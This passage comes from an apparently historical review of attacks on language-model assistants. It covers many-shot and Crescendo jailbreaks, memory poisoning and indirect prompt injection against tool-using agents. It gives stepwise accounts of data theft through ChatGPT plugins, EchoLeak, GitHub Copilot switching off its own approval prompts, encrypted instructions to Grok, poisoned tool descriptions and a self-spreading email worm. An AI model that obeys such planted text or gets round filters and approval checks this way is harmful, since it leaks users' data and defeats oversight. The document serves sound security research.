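Ordinary safety training raised C, the intercept of the power law, but left its exponent α about the same. Anil and colleagues also trained models to refuse many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, then tested them on attacks with up to thirty. This training also raised only C. Limiting the length of the context window would stop the attack, but customers want long windows.

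Changing the prompt was a more effective defense. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 61% of deception requests when the prompt contained 205 examples. Adding a warning before and after the prompt that it might contain a trick reduced the rate to 2%. Showing the model 20 examples of refusals first reduced it only to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured whether the warnings also made the model refuse harmless requests. Anthropic briefed other AI developers before publishing and put some defenses in place on its own systems.

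A later study, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), had more encouraging results from training. It was by Ackerman and Panickssery, the second of whom had also worked on the original study. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 4,000 conversations, some of them many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal. They also used a filter that removes the tags marking who is speaking, so an attacker has to make up fake ones. The fine-tuned model gave almost no harmful answers when attacks contained 48 examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

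On three of four sets of requests, extra examples no longer helped the attacker. On the fourth, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the model would start to comply at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, four times the context window they worked with. Their training attacks contained up to 65 examples, which may be why this training flattened the curve when the earlier training, with up to ten, did not. They tested only one small model.

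Attackers also improved their methods. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) extended the fake conversation with approving remarks and with refusals that are then corrected, and chose example topics to suit the request. This clearly outperformed the original attack in long prompts.

### Crescendo: working up to the request

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a multi-turn attack called Crescendo. The attacker opens with a harmless question, perhaps about the history of a subject, and then asks the model to expand on something in its answer. After a few rounds, the model writes what it would have refused to write at the start. The researchers compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person who has agreed to a small favor is more likely to agree to a large one.

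No single user message looks harmful, and the model writes most of the incriminating text, so a filter that checks the user's messages has little to detect.

An experiment with Llama 2 70B shows how much this matters. The goal was a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked for a history of English profanity, the second for a history of the word, and the third for a paragraph using "it". The model accepted the third request with a probability of 99.9%. Without the first message, this fell to 17.3%. When the third message named the word instead of referring back to it, the probability was below 1%, even after the same two opening messages. (The researchers estimated these figures from how likely the reply was to begin with "Sure" rather than "I", which is a rough measure.)

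They first ran the attack by hand on seven chat systems and models, with ten forbidden tasks and up to four attempts at each. It worked in 69 of the 70 combinations of system and task. In two of these, both on Google's Gemini, the model wrote the answer but an output filter blocked it. Such a filter checks the answer itself, however innocent the conversation looked.

Next they automated the attack with GPT-4, which wrote each question, read the target's reply, and withdrew and reworded any question the target refused. They ran the attack ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks, with up to ten rounds per run. On average, 56% of runs succeeded against GPT-4 and 83% against Gemini Pro. At least one run succeeded on 98% of the tasks against GPT-4 and on all of them against Gemini Pro.

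The many-shot attack succeeded less often in the same comparison, averaging 37% and 35%. But Russinovich and colleagues had no code for it and rebuilt it with 100 examples from another dataset, so these rates may understate its effectiveness. GPT-4 also served as the judge.

Crescendo also depends on the product. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) points out that the attack is harder against a model that keeps no conversation history or has a very short context window. But ChatGPT had kept each conversation's history since its release, and a few short exchanges would have fitted into the context windows of early 2023, so users could have tried Crescendo more than a year before Microsoft's researchers published it.

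### How both attacks fare on newer models

The recent evidence on many-shot attacks is indirect. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports tests of short versions on GPT-5.4. The attack never worked when the examples were plain harmful questions and answers, but it worked 58% of the time when the attacker presented the same content as the inputs and outputs of an abstract operation. OpenAI has apparently trained the model well against the plain format but not the disguised one. Hundreds of plain examples might still work, because Anil and colleagues had already found that ordinary safety training could stop short versions of the attack but not long ones.

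Other researchers have also tested Crescendo, and their results disagree. On GPT-4o, *NEXUS* (2025) reports a success rate of 46%, while *MT-JailBench* (2026) reports 79%. *MT-JailBench* also reports 63% for Gemini 3 Pro, 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5, but *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) reports almost no successes on the same Claude and GPT-5 models. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026) reports 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17% for GPT-4.1, based on only 12 tasks.

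The tests differ in their requests and in how they judge success. Several of these papers also introduce a rival attack and use Crescendo as the baseline, so the researchers had less reason to run Crescendo as well as possible. The very low figures are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. In *CoFiBreak* (2026), Crescendo succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 11% of HarmBench requests in one attempt and on 41% within ten. If all the requests had been equally hard, ten independent attempts would have succeeded on about 68%. The actual rate was lower, probably because the attack works fairly easily on some requests and rarely on others.

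It is also unclear how much of the success comes from gradual escalation. *Automating Deception* (2025) compares attacks with and without the earlier conversation. Including it raised the average success rate by 12 percentage points on GPT-4o but slightly lowered it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker held 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 and got four jailbreaks. Three came in the first round, through a cover story such as academic research. With so few conversations, this shows only that attacks in multi-turn tests can succeed without escalation.

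Companies now also run separate classifiers alongside their models to catch harmful requests and answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examines 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and notes that most do not get past current production classifiers, although the strongest do.

Protection varies a lot between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the best automated attack succeeded on 5% to 9% of harmful requests to three recent Claude models. That attack was an adaptive search rather than Crescendo or a many-shot prompt, so the result indicates only how vulnerable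 these models still are to jailbreaks in general.

### Quantity or kind

The many-shot jailbreak had clear precursors. Rao and colleagues had proposed a few-shot attack in 2023, and Schulhoff and colleagues included it in the HackAPrompt list. In October 2023, Wei, Wang and Wang (not the Wei of *Jailbroken*) published *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Their attack used the same kind of invented questions and answers as the many-shot jailbreak. According to *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, ten examples raised the success rate on Vicuna from 1% to 87%. Anil and colleagues say that the October attack could work even when the examples did not match the final request.

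Whoever named the few-shot attack arguably anticipated the many-shot one. The method is the same, and the power law is a smooth curve with no threshold where a new attack begins. People already knew that models learn more from more examples. A developer who read the HackAPrompt list while preparing a longer context window could easily have repeated the examples a hundred times and checked the result. Anthropic called the attack very simple, noted that others had studied short versions, and thought someone else would probably soon discover it independently.

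A 2023 theoretical paper by Wolf and others, cited by Anil and colleagues, showed that a long enough prompt can bring out any behavior a model is capable of, if the model uses the prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is processing. None of the seven classifications includes this argument.

The few-shot attack barely worked on Claude 2.0, which gave harmful answers at most 0.4% of the time with four examples and at most 1.2% with eight. A tester who tried the attack from the early list with so few examples would have concluded that the model was safe. The defenses also differ, because training that stops the short version may only increase the number of examples the long version needs.

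The companies that built long context windows don't seem to have anticipated the attack either. Anthropic described it as one of the "unforeseen consequences" of a harmless-looking improvement. Anil and colleagues called their work a cautionary tale about attacks that developers had not anticipated or explored before release. If the few-shot entry had been an adequate warning, Anthropic would probably have acted on it, since it sold long context windows and employed experts on jailbreaks.

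The second argument is more convincing, because a warning should help someone find the attack, and this one could easily have reassured them instead. But the few-shot entry did give the mechanism and lacked only one further step, so "Implied" is the right grade.

The reference-event rule gives much the same result. If the short and long versions are one attack, the HackAPrompt paper came too late to predict it, because Wei, Wang and Wang had documented it by October 2023, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had arguably done so in July with their invented dataset of harmful answers. If they are two attacks, naming the short one does not count as naming the long one.

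Crescendo raises a similar difficulty, because virtualization, which also works over several prompts, dates from February 2023 and is on the HackAPrompt list. Other hints that year included Liu and colleagues' suspicion about continuous conversations and the behavior of Bing Chat, which Anil and colleagues recall drifted during long conversations until Microsoft restricted it. But Crescendo differs from virtualization in that it builds on the model's own answers and doesn't need a scene in which the forbidden request makes sense.

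Both attacks fit the categories of Damianakis and Psounis, faked conversation and commitment, but those date from two years after the attacks.

### Reference events and grades

The reference event for many-shot jailbreaks is the paper by Anil and colleagues, which Anthropic released on 2 April 2024. For gradual multi-turn attacks, it is the Crescendo paper, published the same month by Russinovich and colleagues. They compare Crescendo with other multi-turn attacks from around that time. Using one of those as the reference event would not change the grades, because all seven classifications date from 2023 or earlier. A reader who considers virtualization the same attack as Crescendo would date gradual multi-turn attacks to February 2023, and only Perez and Ribeiro's classification would then be clearly early enough to grade.

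The HackAPrompt grades are the most open to dispute. Someone who thinks describing a closely related attack is enough warning could raise both grades to "named".

| Classification | Many-shot jailbreaks | Gradual multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022 | Label only: "goal hijacking" fits a prompt full of examples as well as any other prompt | Label only: "goal hijacking" could happen over a conversation, but they considered only single prompts |
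| Greshake and colleagues, February 2023 | Label only: they expected longer inputs to make injected instructions more effective, but did not mention examples | Absent: their attacker is an outsider who plants text, not a user in conversation with the model |
| NIST draft, March 2023 | Label only: its glossary entry on prompt injection covers any malicious instruction that makes a system write about a prohibited topic | Label only: the same entry fits loosely, though each message in the attack looks harmless |
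| Liu and colleagues, May 2023 | Label only: "attention shifting" includes asking a model to continue a text | Implied: they suspected that restrictions were weaker in a continuous conversation |
| Wei and colleagues, July 2023 | Implied: they tested an invented dataset of harmful answers, but not the effect of its length | Implied: they asked how well attacks over several rounds would work, but described none |
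| OWASP, August 2023 | Label only: "prompt injection" covers any text a user types to override instructions | Label only: the same heading fits, with nothing about several turns |
| HackAPrompt, late 2023 | Implied: it listed the few-shot attack without asking whether more examples would help | Implied: it listed virtualization, which builds up a context over several prompts |

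## 2024 to 2026: attacks that poison an assistant's memory

Malicious text in an assistant's memory keeps working after the user opens a new chat, unlike a many-shot prompt or a gradual conversation, because the assistant reads it again in later sessions. Greshake and colleagues showed this with a mock assistant in February 2023, a year before ChatGPT had a memory. This makes memory poisoning the best candidate among the nine families for a successful forecast.

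### How assistants remember

Chatting with a language model doesn't change the model, so to give an assistant memory, the software around the model has to save text and put it back into the model's input later.

ChatGPT's model has a tool for saving short notes, and the software adds these notes to the instructions at the start of each new chat.

Many agents keep records of past tasks, each with the request and the steps the agent took. When a new request arrives, the software computes its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the request's meaning. It then finds the records with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the model's prompt as worked examples.

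Other systems keep summaries. *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (Atkins, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes how BlenderBot 2, an open chatbot from Facebook, does this. A second model summarizes each message unless it detects nothing worth keeping. Before each reply, the chatbot looks up the five most relevant summaries.

To poison any of these memories, an attacker has to get text written into it. The text must then survive when the software merges or rewrites entries, reappear in a later session, and change what the model does. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the instruction as a preference might leak every later invoice too.

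### Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and rolled it out widely that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May, Rehberger tried to plant memories through a Google document, an uploaded image and a web page, and succeeded with the document and the image, according to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*. ChatGPT turned each bullet point in the document into a separate memory and used the memories in new chats. Rehberger could also plant dozens of memories at once, or delete everything ChatGPT had saved about the user.

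The web page attack failed at first. ChatGPT read the planted text but did not call the memory tool, apparently because OpenAI had added a defense for browsing. Rehberger got past the defense a few times, but not reliably, by combining the memory request with a request for a picture or by delaying the memory request until a later message.

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger then combined planted memories with an older trick, covered in the Black Hat talk, that leaks a user's data through the address of an image. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI had known about this leak since April 2023 and had partly fixed it in the web version that December, but the new Mac app still had it.

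After reading one malicious web page or document, ChatGPT would save an instruction in its memory to send all of the user's later messages, and its own replies, to the attacker. Rehberger reported the full attack in June 2024. OpenAI fixed the leak in the Mac app in September, but web pages and documents could still write memories.

### AgentPoison

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, July 2024) describes an attack on agents that look up stored records. It assumes that the attacker can add a few records to the store and knows which program computes the embeddings. Each planted record contains an ordinary request, a short trigger phrase and a harmful action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent. If a user's request contains the trigger, the agent should retrieve the planted records and copy the action.

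A search program finds the trigger, much as one finds the suffixes used in jailbreaks. It looks for a phrase x that minimizes

−D(x) + λ × S(x)

D(x) is the average embedding distance between requests containing the trigger phrase x and the clusters of ordinary records. S(x) is the average distance of those requests from their own center, and λ sets the balance between D(x) and S(x). When the score is low, requests containing the trigger lie close together and far from the ordinary records, so the planted records are the nearest ones. The program also checks that the trigger reads naturally and that the model takes the harmful action.

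Chen and colleagues tested three agents, each with two language models and two kinds of retrieval.

| Agent | Records in the store | Planted records | Tests that ended in the intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 (0.09%) | 55–60% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 (0.04%) | 59–73% |
| Health records | 700 | 2 (0.3%) | 54–69% |

The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, but that matches only the rate at which agents retrieved nothing but planted records (81%). The attack caused the intended harm in 63% of tests. According to the abstract, planted records also made up less than 0.1% of the records for every agent, but at least one agent had two among 700, or about 0.3%. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point on average.

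Even the 63% is hard to interpret. In one test of a rival method, the health agent retrieved nothing but planted records 9% of the time, yet the harm occurred 46% of the time. Perhaps one planted record among several is often enough, or perhaps the agent sometimes makes such mistakes without an attack. The results don't include the rate of harm for unattacked agents.

An attacker can realistically add records when an agent draws on Wikipedia or another source that outsiders can edit, but adding them to a private memory is much less realistic. Knowing the embedding program matters less, because the triggers often worked with other programs, including a closed one from OpenAI. The least realistic assumption is that a user's request will contain the trigger, since an ordinary user has no reason to type it and an attacker who can alter users' requests has simpler ways to cause harm.

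### Poisoning memory by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who can only use the agent as any other user does. The agent stores everyone's requests in one shared memory. In their medical example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now filed under B.
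2. The agent follows the note, and the software stores the question together with the agent's reasoning.
3. The attacker repeats the question with a shorter note. The agent retrieves its earlier records and reasons in the same way.
4. After several rounds the note is gone. The stored question looks ordinary, but the stored reasoning still switches the patients.
5. Another user asks about A, and the agent retrieves these records and copies the switch.

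The researchers tested this attack on a shopping agent, a health agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The agents produced the planted reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions. Victims' later questions triggered that reasoning 76.8% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 57% on one set of hospital records to 99% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

However, the attacker supplied a large share of the memory. In most tests, 15 of about 65 questions (23%) came from the attacker, who submitted each one in several shortened versions. When the researchers increased the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of hospital records dropped from 69% to 31%. It stayed above 80% on the other set and for the shopping agent. A busy service would have far more ordinary records than any of these tests.

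The assumption of shared memory is realistic for some agents, such as a company's internal agent that learns from all its staff, but it fits the main consumer assistants less well. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's setting for improving the model for everyone as an example of sharing, but ChatGPT keeps saved memories in each user's profile. Separate memories would block the basic attack, though the researchers note that an attacker could still hijack someone's account.

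Screening the questions was less effective. When asked to flag anything risky, GPT-4o caught 123 of 135 malicious questions on one set of hospital records, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. For the shopping agent, it caught only 53 of 135 malicious questions.

### How planted text fares in different memories

By November 2026, Yang and colleagues had compared five open-source memory systems under a more realistic attack. The attacker adds text once to something the agent reads, such as an email, and does nothing else. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, continues with ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking or messaging. The table shows results for plain planted text when all the tasks in a series come from the same area.

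| Memory system | Planted text stored, at least in part | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% | 90% | 21% |
| Memora (linked facts and past sessions) | 98% | 86% | 20% |
| Letta (layers of memory) | 99% | 65% | 15% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% | 57% | 8% |
| Graphiti (a graph of relations) | 98% | 33% | 8% |

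Four of the five systems stored the text almost every time, so most of the differences arose after storage. Graphiti kept whole sessions but retrieved only short facts about relations, which could leave out the planted instruction. Mem0 condensed each session into facts and often lost the instruction.

Having a second model rewrite the planted text using feedback from trial runs raised the share of later tasks affected to between 9% and 46%. The text also spread, because an agent that obeyed it could save a record of doing so, which then looked like a precedent.

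A fuller memory gave some protection. In series that mixed all four areas, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then obeyed the planted text in at most 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But because the series were long, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of those with Memora. A new user's assistant may therefore be easier to poison than one with years of notes, although poisoning the latter could do more harm.

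### Attacks on products, and use outside research

Researchers have continued to find ways to attack commercial assistants. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that in 2025 Rehberger planted lasting memories in Google's Gemini, even though Google restricted the use of sensitive tools while Gemini was reading untrusted material. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a shared file that makes ChatGPT save an instruction to carry out the attacker's task before answering any question. According to SecurityWeek, Radware reported its findings to OpenAI in September 2025 and OpenAI released a fix on 16 December.

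The first well-documented use outside research came from ordinary companies that wanted publicity. Microsoft (2026) checked links in emails for 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, intended to plant advertising in assistants' memories. Most were behind buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies included health and financial services and one security vendor. A free software package provided the code for such buttons.

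Microsoft did not count how many of these attempts changed an assistant's memory. Their success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce the behavior in its own Copilot.

Criminals later used a similar attack. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes more than 34 malicious software packages that stole passwords and cryptocurrency and planted altered instruction files for the coding assistants Claude Code and Cursor. The assistants read these files when they work on a project, so the planted text can last from session to session. This is a borderline case of memory poisoning because developers normally write the files themselves and the assistant doesn't save them as memories.

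### The lead time

Greshake and colleagues published their memory test on 23 February 2023. The length of their lead depends on which later event counts.

| Event | Date | Months after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| False memories planted in BlenderBot 2 | April 2023 | About 1.5 |
| Planted memories in ChatGPT | May 2024 | 15 |
| Microsoft's report on companies | February 2026 | 36 |
| Criminal campaign with planted instruction files | May 2026 | 39 |

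The 36 months are an upper limit, since the companies must have started before Microsoft reported on them. The ChatGPT attack came after 15 months, but ChatGPT had no memory for the first 12 of them, so Rehberger needed only about three.

The BlenderBot attack weakens the case that Greshake and colleagues anticipated memory poisoning long before it happened. Atkins and colleagues assumed that an attacker could chat briefly with the victim's bot. BlenderBot 2 mostly remembered personal remarks, so they combined each false claim with a personal remark, such as a favorite ice cream flavor. The bot saved the false claim from 114 of 150 such combinations, or 76%. When they later asked about the topic, the bot was 328% more likely to state the claim as fact if it was in memory.

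The BlenderBot 2 attack is weaker than Rehberger's because it plants false claims rather than commands and requires access to the conversation. It is still memory poisoning, since the false claims are stored in memory and affect later answers. LLaVA counted as a released model for image attacks, so BlenderBot 2 must count as one here. The reference event therefore dates from April 2023, and the formal lead is about six weeks.

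### Testing the forecast

The attack in the warning works much like the one that succeeded against ChatGPT. In both, an assistant reads planted text, uses its own tool to save part of it, and obeys it in a new session. The main difference is that ChatGPT received its notes automatically in every chat, which made the real attack easier because the user did not have to ask about an earlier chat. Greshake and colleagues had also suggested that an assistant could leak data by requesting a web address containing it, but they had not combined this with planting instructions in memory. Rehberger's planted memory made ChatGPT leak data in roughly this way.

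The 2023 paper also mentioned that attackers might trick users into pasting text, and the companies' summary buttons are an easier version of this. It warned that memory was a target, but did not anticipate that attackers would reach it through AgentPoison's computed triggers or the shared memory that Dong and colleagues exploited.

It was easy to predict that assistants would get memories, because BlenderBot 2 already had one. Atkins and colleagues also expected businesses to add long-term memory to make chatbots more engaging. Their study used 12,890 test conversations and was almost certainly under way before February 2023, so at least two teams independently saw that a chatbot's memory could be attacked. Greshake and colleagues contributed the link between memory and indirect prompt injection, which lets a stranger plant text in the memory of a victim's assistant without talking to the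 assistant.

There is little sign that the warning changed how companies built memory. When OpenAI introduced the feature a year later, it was on by default, and ChatGPT saved notes without asking, telling the user only afterwards. Asking first would have been an obvious precaution for anyone who took the 2023 test seriously. Rehberger was still recommending confirmation for risky tool use in 2024. Users could inspect and delete their memories, but that control is also useful for privacy, so it may not have been a response to the warning.

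ChatGPT later began using a separate model to read web pages, one without access to the user's memories. In *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, Tenable presumes that this was meant to limit injections. Its researchers got around the separation by making the browsing model print instructions, which ChatGPT then followed. No evidence links the separation to the 2023 paper, and OpenAI had more recent reasons to want it, including Rehberger's reports. The open-source systems that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 still saved planted text from untrusted sources.

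None of this lowers the grade, which depends on what a reader could have learned and not on whether anyone acted on it.

### Grades

Only three classifications came out before the BlenderBot attack. For readers who consider that attack too different, the last column shows what would change with Rehberger's attack as the reference event.

| Classification | Grade | With Rehberger's attack as the reference event |
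|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022 | Label only: "goal hijacking" fits any text that changes a model's task, including text from memory | Same |
| Greshake and colleagues, February 2023 | Demonstrated: planted text in a mock assistant's notes took control again after a reset | Same |
| NIST draft, March 2023 | Label only: a tampered memory is a loss of "integrity", but "poisoning" in the draft meant tampering with training | Same |
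| Liu and colleagues, May 2023 | No grade: too late | Absent: their ten patterns are ways of wording a prompt, with nothing about storage |
| Wei and colleagues, July 2023 | No grade: too late | Absent: their two causes explain why models fail to refuse, and a planted memory need not ask for anything forbidden |
| OWASP, August 2023 | No grade: too late | Label only: "prompt injection" fits the planted text, but no entry covers stored memory |
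| HackAPrompt, late 2023 | No grade: too late | Label only: "malicious actions" could include a harmful call to a memory tool |

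## 2024 to 2026: attacks on agents that use tools

Planted text can do more when an agent has more tools, and the agent's memory determines how long the text keeps working. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues gave a mock assistant an email account. Within three months, Rehberger was stealing email through a real assistant.

### The plugin demonstrations of 2023

Some of ChatGPT's plugins acted in the user's name, and Zapier's was especially powerful because it connected ChatGPT to email, file storage and Slack. On 19 May 2023, Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, drew attention to Rehberger's attack as the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins that Willison had seen. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* gives the steps:

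1. The user opens a web page in ChatGPT with a browsing plugin called WebPilot.
2. Planted text on the page tells ChatGPT to find the user's latest email, and ChatGPT fetches it through Zapier.
3. ChatGPT summarizes the email in 20 words and adds the summary to the end of a web address that belongs to the attacker.
4. ChatGPT opens that address with WebPilot, which delivers the summary to the attacker's server.

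The attacker doesn't have to own the page, because anyone who can add text to it, such as a commenter, can plant the instructions.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. ChatGPT had permission to read the mail, but the web page did not. Zapier responded by asking the user to confirm such actions while logged in. A plain confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because an attacker could have used planted text to tell ChatGPT to open the link itself.

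Other plugins had the same weakness. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* found that 51 of the 445 plugins OpenAI had approved used OAuth, the usual standard for letting one service act on a user's behalf at another. Rehberger sampled a few and found more that exposed personal data or let an attacker run code on remote machines. One was the plugin that made private code repositories public. An attacker could also use it to steal the code. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out that even a plugin that could only read data was dangerous, because ChatGPT had several other ways to send the data out.

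### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal company data by sending one email. Their target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how it worked:

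1. The attacker sends an employee a long email. It reads like instructions to the employee and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions lets it through.
2. The email repeats its instructions under many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. Copilot looks up material relevant to each question, so the variety makes it more likely to retrieve part of the email.
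3. The employee asks Copilot about one of these topics. Copilot puts the email into the model's input along with internal documents.
4. The planted instructions tell the model to take the most sensitive information in its input and add it to the attacker's web address.
5. Copilot deletes outside links from its answers, but it misses a less common format that puts the address on a separate line.
6. The address is marked as an image, so the employee's browser requests it without a click.
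7. The browser accepts images only from a list of approved sites. One of these sites hosts a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, and it passes the stolen data to the attacker.

The email also says not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer doesn't reveal where the instructions came from.

EchoLeak is usually called a zero-click attack because the employee never has to open the email or click on anything. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) include this condition in their threat model by assuming that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally.

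Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security disclosed it on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customer data stolen this way.

EchoLeak was new in that it needed neither a click nor a visit to a malicious page, but some claims about its novelty go too far. Ravia calls it the first practical attack on a language model application that adversaries could weaponize, and Reddy and Gujral write that such attacks were largely considered theoretical before it. However, the plugin attack had stolen real email two years earlier. Rehberger also lists a February 2024 flaw in the same Copilot, which Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox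 and hide the results as invisible characters in a link, which the user had to click.

A similar attack called Shadowleak left even less evidence. A planted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, when connected to Gmail, collect data from the inbox and visit the attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might show no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

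### Running code and encrypting instructions

GitHub Copilot, a product for programmers, has an agent mode that edits files and runs commands. It normally asks the programmer before running a command, but it could write to a project's files without asking. One of those files held the project's settings, including an experimental setting that turned off all requests for approval.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes the attack, CVE-2025-53773. Instructions planted in source code, a web page or a tool's output first direct Copilot to change that setting. The change takes effect immediately, and the instructions then direct Copilot to run the attacker's command. The demonstration opened the calculator, a traditional harmless proof that an attacker can run programs. The attack also worked with instructions that the programmer could not see, though less reliably.

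Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and it released a fix in August. Two other researchers had also found the flaw. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), listed no known exploitation as of 13 August.

An attack on xAI's Grok in August 2026 targeted the filters that scan a page for suspicious instructions. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* describes encrypting the instructions with AES, a standard cipher, so that a filter finds only meaningless characters. The page also includes the key, and when a user asks for a summary, Grok decrypts the text in its own programming environment and treats the result as trustworthy. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), the decrypted instructions tell Grok to build a supposed second decryption key from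 the user's personal data, which Grok sends to the attacker's address. Adversa AI had reported the flaw in June, but the attack still worked in August.

Greshake and colleagues had predicted the decryption step in May 2023. The attack also fits Wei and colleagues' warning about filters that are less capable than the model they protect.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Developers used to write separate code to connect each assistant to each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for these connections. *AgentRedBench* (2026) credits the MCP specification to Anthropic in 2024. With a shared format, connecting ten assistants to a hundred services takes 110 programs, one for each assistant and each service, instead of a thousand separate connections.

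The owner of a service runs a program called an MCP server, which sends the assistant a list of tools. Each entry contains the tool's name, the inputs it needs and a description in ordinary language. The assistant's software puts this list into the model's input so that the model can select one.

An attacker can therefore put malicious instructions in a tool's description. For example, the description of a tool for adding numbers might tell the model to read the user's password file first and send the contents along with the numbers. When the user asks for a sum, the model may then send the passwords to the tool. Inspecting the tool's code for malicious commands would not reveal the problem, because the code only receives what the model sends.

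A tool's description can also affect how the model uses other tools. The model reads it when choosing among all the available tools, so instructions in a description from one server can lead the model to misuse an email tool from another. This can happen even if the model never calls the poisoned tool. A malicious web page, by contrast, has no effect until the assistant opens it.

Damianakis and Psounis report that MCP treats tool descriptions as untrusted by default. In their summary of AI companies' rules, tool definitions generally rank alongside the developer's instructions, but MCP descriptions rank at the bottom with web pages and uploaded files. Nothing inside the model enforces this ranking or others like it. The model also cannot ignore the descriptions, because it needs them to use the tools. It has to rely on what a description says about the tool's purpose without following any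 other instructions in the same text.

Damianakis and Psounis count poisoned descriptions as a new channel for familiar kinds of attack text, which is reasonable in a scheme that sorts attacks by how the text works. But a developer deciding which text to inspect needs to know about the channel, and the attack's wording may be entirely ordinary.

### Self-spreading prompts

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a more complete version of the email worm that Greshake and colleagues had tried on a mock assistant. They called it Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It targets email assistants that store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when writing a new message.

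The attacker's email has three working parts: j, a jailbreak that makes the model cooperate; r, an order to copy the text; and m, an order to do something harmful. If G is the model and "+" joins pieces of text, the attack works when

G(a + j + r + m + b) = c + j + r + m + p + d

where a, b, c and d are ordinary text and p is the result of the harmful order, such as a list of private facts from the user's other emails. All three working parts reappear in the output, so the output can attack the next model in the same way.

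The first assistant stores the attacker's email. Later, while the user is writing to someone else, the assistant retrieves that email as background, and the model adds private facts and a copy of the attack to the new message. The recipient's assistant stores that message, and the process repeats. The attacker only has to send the first email and doesn't need to know which model or search method the assistants use.

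Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose correspondence became public. It compromised about one new assistant for every five emails the model wrote. At that rate, an assistant that writes 20 emails a day would infect about four others daily if every recipient used a similar assistant and none was already infected. Real recipients use many email programs, so an actual worm would probably spread more slowly.

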